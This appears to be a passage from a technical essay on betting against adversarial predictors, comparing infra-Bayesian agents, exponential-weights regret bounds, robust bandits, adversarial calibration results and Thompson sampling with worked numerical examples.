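The better plan is to say "tails". But once the coin has landed heads, either answer could earn 0 or 1, so an agent who only conditions both environments no longer prefers the plan. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding this reward gives the numbers in the table, so the agent sticks to the plan.

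These plans are deterministic. With a private coin, the agent could say "heads" a quarter of the time after heads and guarantee 0.625. Diffractor and Vanessa don't assume such a coin, because they treat a random number generator as part of the environment. The generator could be biased, or the environment might be able to read it.

They use what they call the Nirvana trick to handle an opponent with foresight. Each environment in the set contains a fixed guess about the agent's policy, and an agent who contradicts the guess gets an infinite reward. The worst environment for any policy is therefore one whose guess is correct. Against Omega, buying and selling are both worth −1/2 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. Gelb's infra-Bayesian bettor also refuses, although a bettor with a truly private coin could have earned 5 cents a round.

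Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment where some probabilities were unknown. It was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave behind a visible thousand dollars. The agent chose the better option, which is to take only the closed box.

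### Two experts and alternating winners

A bettor who can randomize privately can use her record to set the odds of her coin, instead of choosing between the record and a fair coin. Suppose horses A and B race repeatedly and alternate wins, starting with A. One expert always backs A and the other always backs B, so each is right half the time.

One rule is to follow the expert with more successes and toss a coin if they are tied. The experts are tied before every odd race, so the bettor is right in half of those races. Before every even race, the first expert is one ahead, so she backs A, but B wins. Overall, she is right 25% of the time. If she broke ties in favour of B, she would never be right.

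Another rule gives each expert a weight, halves it after every mistake, and follows an expert at random with probability proportional to the weights. The weights are equal before odd races. Before even races they are 2 to 1 in favour of A, so she backs B only a third of the time. Her success rate is the average of 1/2 and 1/3, which is 5/12. A smaller penalty raises her success rate here, but she takes longer to favour the better expert if there is one.

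| Rule | Right when the winners alternate | Expected mistakes in 100 races if A always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | 25% | 0.5 |
| Multiply weight by 0.5 after a mistake | 41.7% | 1.3 |
| Multiply weight by 0.9 after a mistake | 48.7% | 6.8 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50 |

The example presents following the leader as the simplest Bayesian strategy. A Bayesian follows the leader if she starts from a uniform prior and believes that A wins each race with the same unknown probability. A Bayesian whose prior included alternation would soon predict every race correctly. Critics of the example also asked how often reality is tailored to defeat a particular rule. This rarely happens with a neutral bookie, but Omega does it in every round.

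### A bound on the regret

The weighting rule has a guarantee that holds for any sequence. Suppose there are N experts and T rounds, and each expert's loss in each round is between 0 and 1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and after a loss of ℓ the bettor multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η sets the size of the penalty. She follows each expert with probability equal to its share of the total weight W.

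In one round, W shrinks by the factor Σ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ), where pᵢ is expert i's share. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, says that this factor is at most e^(−ηa + η²/8), where a = Σ pᵢℓᵢ is the bettor's own expected loss. W starts at N, so if her expected losses total L, after T rounds

W ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

W is also at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

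L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals

√(T ln N / 2).

This is a bound on her regret, here meaning how far she falls behind the best single expert in hindsight.

| Experts | Bound for 100 rounds | Bound for 10,000 rounds | Per round, over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 59 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 186 | 0.019 |
| 1 billion | 32.2 | 322 | 0.032 |

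With two experts and 100 races, the best η is about 0.24, so she multiplies an expert's weight by 0.79 after each mistake that expert makes. If the winners alternate, she is right about 47 times, 3 fewer than each expert.

The essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* uses such guarantees to argue that a bettor can do nearly as well as the best of a billion other people, no matter how their results are correlated. The guarantee is only relative, so if all of those people do badly, the bettor will also do badly.

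The opponent may know the rule and all the weights, but can't see which expert she draws. If he could, he would make her wrong in every round. At least one of the two horse experts would be right half the time or more, so her regret would be at least T/2. He can do the same to any deterministic rule.

The predictor can use this against Omega by treating "always buy" and "always sell" as two experts. At a price of 1/2, their gains sum to zero, so at least one of them finishes at zero or above. The table compares total gains over 10,000 bets, assuming Omega can't see private coin tosses.

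| Rule | Omega | Neutral bookie, θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior bettor | −5,000 | Nearly 2,000 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses every bet | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential weights | −59 at worst | At least 1,941 |

The second and last rows and the right-hand column use expected gains. The rule keeps nearly all the profit from the harmless bookie and limits losses to the hostile one. If prices vary, the experts can instead be 101 rules that each buy below a threshold and sell above it, with thresholds at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Gains then have twice the range, so the bound doubles to about 304 for 10,000 bets. A bettor who knew that θ was 0.7 would expect to earn 2,900 from uniformly random prices, and the weighting rule would earn at least about 2,596.

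### An opponent who sees the choice but has limits

Private randomness doesn't help the predictor against a bookie who moves after seeing her choice. She can still do well if there are limits on what he can do and she can learn them. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced this problem, later renamed robust bandits.

Suppose she can buy a ticket at 0.5 on either of two machines. After she chooses, the bookie sets θ anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 on the red machine, or from 0.3 to 0.9 on the blue one. Red guarantees her an average gain of 0.1 and blue could lose her 0.2 on average, but she doesn't know these limits at the start. Her regret is now how far she falls short of 0.1 per round, the most that someone who knew the limits could guarantee.

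Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, derived general bounds for games like this. They point out that a bettor with low regret in this sense also exploits a harmless opponent to some extent. Such an opponent may fit several sets of limits, and the bettor earns at least about as much as the most favourable set guarantees.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an efficient method for one class of these problems, those with linear constraints on the average outcome. The method's regret grows roughly as √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to discover every constraint on the opponent, because options the opponent never uses don't hurt her. They also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so the method may not extend very far.

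### Is this statistics?

In response to the *Fervent Defense* essay, Chris Stucchio objected that betting against an omniscient opponent is game theory, not statistics. There is no distribution to estimate, and the essay counted the weighting rule as frequentist only because it had labelled every non-Bayesian method that way. By the same logic, Stucchio wrote, solving the wave equation would be frequentist electromagnetism. When the environment is not adversarial, people may lose interest in a product, but not to spite whoever predicted they would buy it.

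Stucchio is right about the label, since the coin flip protects the predictor by hiding her choice and doesn't estimate anything. But the regret bound holds for every sequence, including those from indifferent sources, so it is still useful to a predictor who doesn't know whether her source is adversarial.

Stucchio also found it strange that an opponent could predict a deterministic plan but not the output of a computer's random number generator. This is a fair criticism of applying the bound to Omega and is similar to Diffractor and Vanessa's reason for not assuming private randomness.

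Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the essay differently, writing that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge rather than a toolbox, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why.

### Logarithmic loss

Under logarithmic loss, the penalty in van Ommen's die example, ordinary Bayesian updating has a worst-case guarantee without any randomizing. Let each expert be a complete probability model, with a prior weight wₖ. The Bayesian's probability for the whole sequence is the weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, so it is at least wₖ times the probability from expert k. Taking logarithms gives

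her total loss ≤ expert k's total loss − ln wₖ.

With N equally weighted experts, her regret is at most ln N, no matter how long the sequence is or who chose it. This bound is about 0.7 for two experts and 20.7 for a billion. Bayesian updating is the same as the weighting rule with η = 1, because multiplying an expert's weight by e^(−ℓ) here means multiplying it by the probability the expert gave to the outcome.

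After 100 of the alternating coins that Omega showed her, the uniform-prior predictor has lost 50 on tickets, while someone who always bought would have broken even. Under logarithmic loss, however, the same forecasts give her a total loss of 71.4, compared with 69.3 for someone who always says 1/2. Nearly all her forecasts were close to 1/2, so they were never badly wrong. Because she bets whole tickets, even a tiny difference between her price and 1/2 leads to a full-sized bet, and Omega exploits that jump.

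### Calibration against an adversary

The same jump matters for calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a coherent Bayesian who forecasts day by day assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, including on any subset of days that someone picks using only information available before each outcome.

Dawid thought this was a problem for coherence. Suppose a forecaster names a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out to be above it. She still has to give a probability of 1/2 to the next temperature being above the median she names for it. If she corrects her forecasts for past errors, she is no longer following her original prior. Dawid wondered whether some prior might avoid the conflict by being calibrated on every possible sequence.

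*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that for any prior, nature can compute the forecast and then use a different probability. If the forecast is at most 1/2, nature adds 1/2 to it, so rain follows a 30% forecast 80% of the time. If the forecast is above 1/2, nature uses a probability below 1/2. Every forecast value that recurs indefinitely is then wrong. In 1985 Dawid described a simpler strategy, in which nature makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Nachbar's opponent uses much the same strategy.

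Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that randomizing reverses the result, because a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated on any sequence. Suppose she announces 49% or 51% with equal probability. Nature has to decide whether it rains before seeing which forecast she announces, so rain is about equally common after both. If it rains half the time, both forecasts are accurate to within one percentage point. If it rains more often, she can move to higher forecasts.

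Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that the calibration error can shrink no faster than about 1/√T in general. If nature sees the random draw, the error may not shrink at all. They also showed that the error shrinks like 1/T without randomizing if the forecaster announces a narrow interval, such as 49% to 51%, and the scorer uses whichever end is closer to the outcome. According to *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), a deterministic forecaster can also satisfy a weaker standard called continuous calibration.

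Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters when it rains every other day. One always forecasts a 50% chance of rain, and the other forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average squared error of 0.25 and the second has an error of 0.

### When every prior over the experts fails

The guarantee for logarithmic loss depends on the best expert having positive prior weight. A prior can give every expert positive weight if the experts can be listed, but some classes are too large for that. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) constructs a class for which every Bayesian with a prior over the experts has regret that grows linearly with time, even though another predictor's regret grows sublinearly.

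For a fixed frequency of ones, say 11%, each infinite sequence of zeros and ones with about that frequency has its own expert. As long as the data match the sequence, the expert assigns a one a probability of 11%. After the first mismatch, it predicts the symbol 2 forever.

If the data follow one of these sequences, its expert loses about 0.5 bits per symbol (logarithmic loss with base 2). But after n symbols there are roughly 2^(0.5n) sequences to tell apart, so any prior must give most of them very little weight. Averaged over the sequences, this adds another 0.5 bits per symbol to the Bayesian's loss, so her regret is about 500 bits after 1,000 symbols. A forecaster who says 11% every time loses only 0.5 bits per symbol. Ryabko's successful predictor mixes this forecaster with two others, and all three are outside the class.

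So a Bayesian would do well here if her prior included the simple forecaster. Ryabko also proved that if the true source belongs to the class, then for any predictor, some Bayesian loses at most about 8 log n more than that predictor. He recommends using a class large enough to contain the true source, even if much of the class is unpredictable. He says the conclusions are not about Bayesian versus non-Bayesian inference. In his example, combining the experts by exponential weights would also fail.

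### A prior over the opponent's future moves

*An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) gives the kind of Bayesian explanation Yudkowsky asked for. Thompson sampling picks each action with probability equal to the learner's probability that it is the best one. In the paper, the learner has a prior over what the adversary will do. In each round she draws one possible future from this prior, adds its rewards to those already recorded, and follows the expert with the highest total.

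Suppose the predictor's prior treats each of 100 horse races as a fair coin toss. When horse A is one win ahead early on, the results she imagines for the remaining races usually outweigh the lead, so she backs A only 54% of the time. With the same lead before the last race, she backs A 75% of the time. If the winners alternate, she is right about 46.5 times in 100, and if A always wins, she makes about 4 mistakes. Both scores are within 4 correct predictions of the best expert's.

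Terenin and Negrea split the learner's regret into the regret she expected under her prior and the excess that arises because the real adversary doesn't follow that prior. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a prior of independent normal rewards, they state a total bound of 2√(T ln N), though the inequalities in their paper add up to 4√(T ln N) at best. Both bounds grow at the same rate as the bound for exponential weights, which is about 1.4√(T ln N) on this scale.

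They recommend priors under which every expert has the same expected reward in the next round, whatever has happened so far. An adversary drawn from such a prior gives the learner nothing to exploit, but she also expects the same total reward from every strategy, including following the leader, which was right only 25% of the time when the winning expert alternated. The prior sets the probabilities for her random choice, but maximizing expected reward gives her no reason to randomize.
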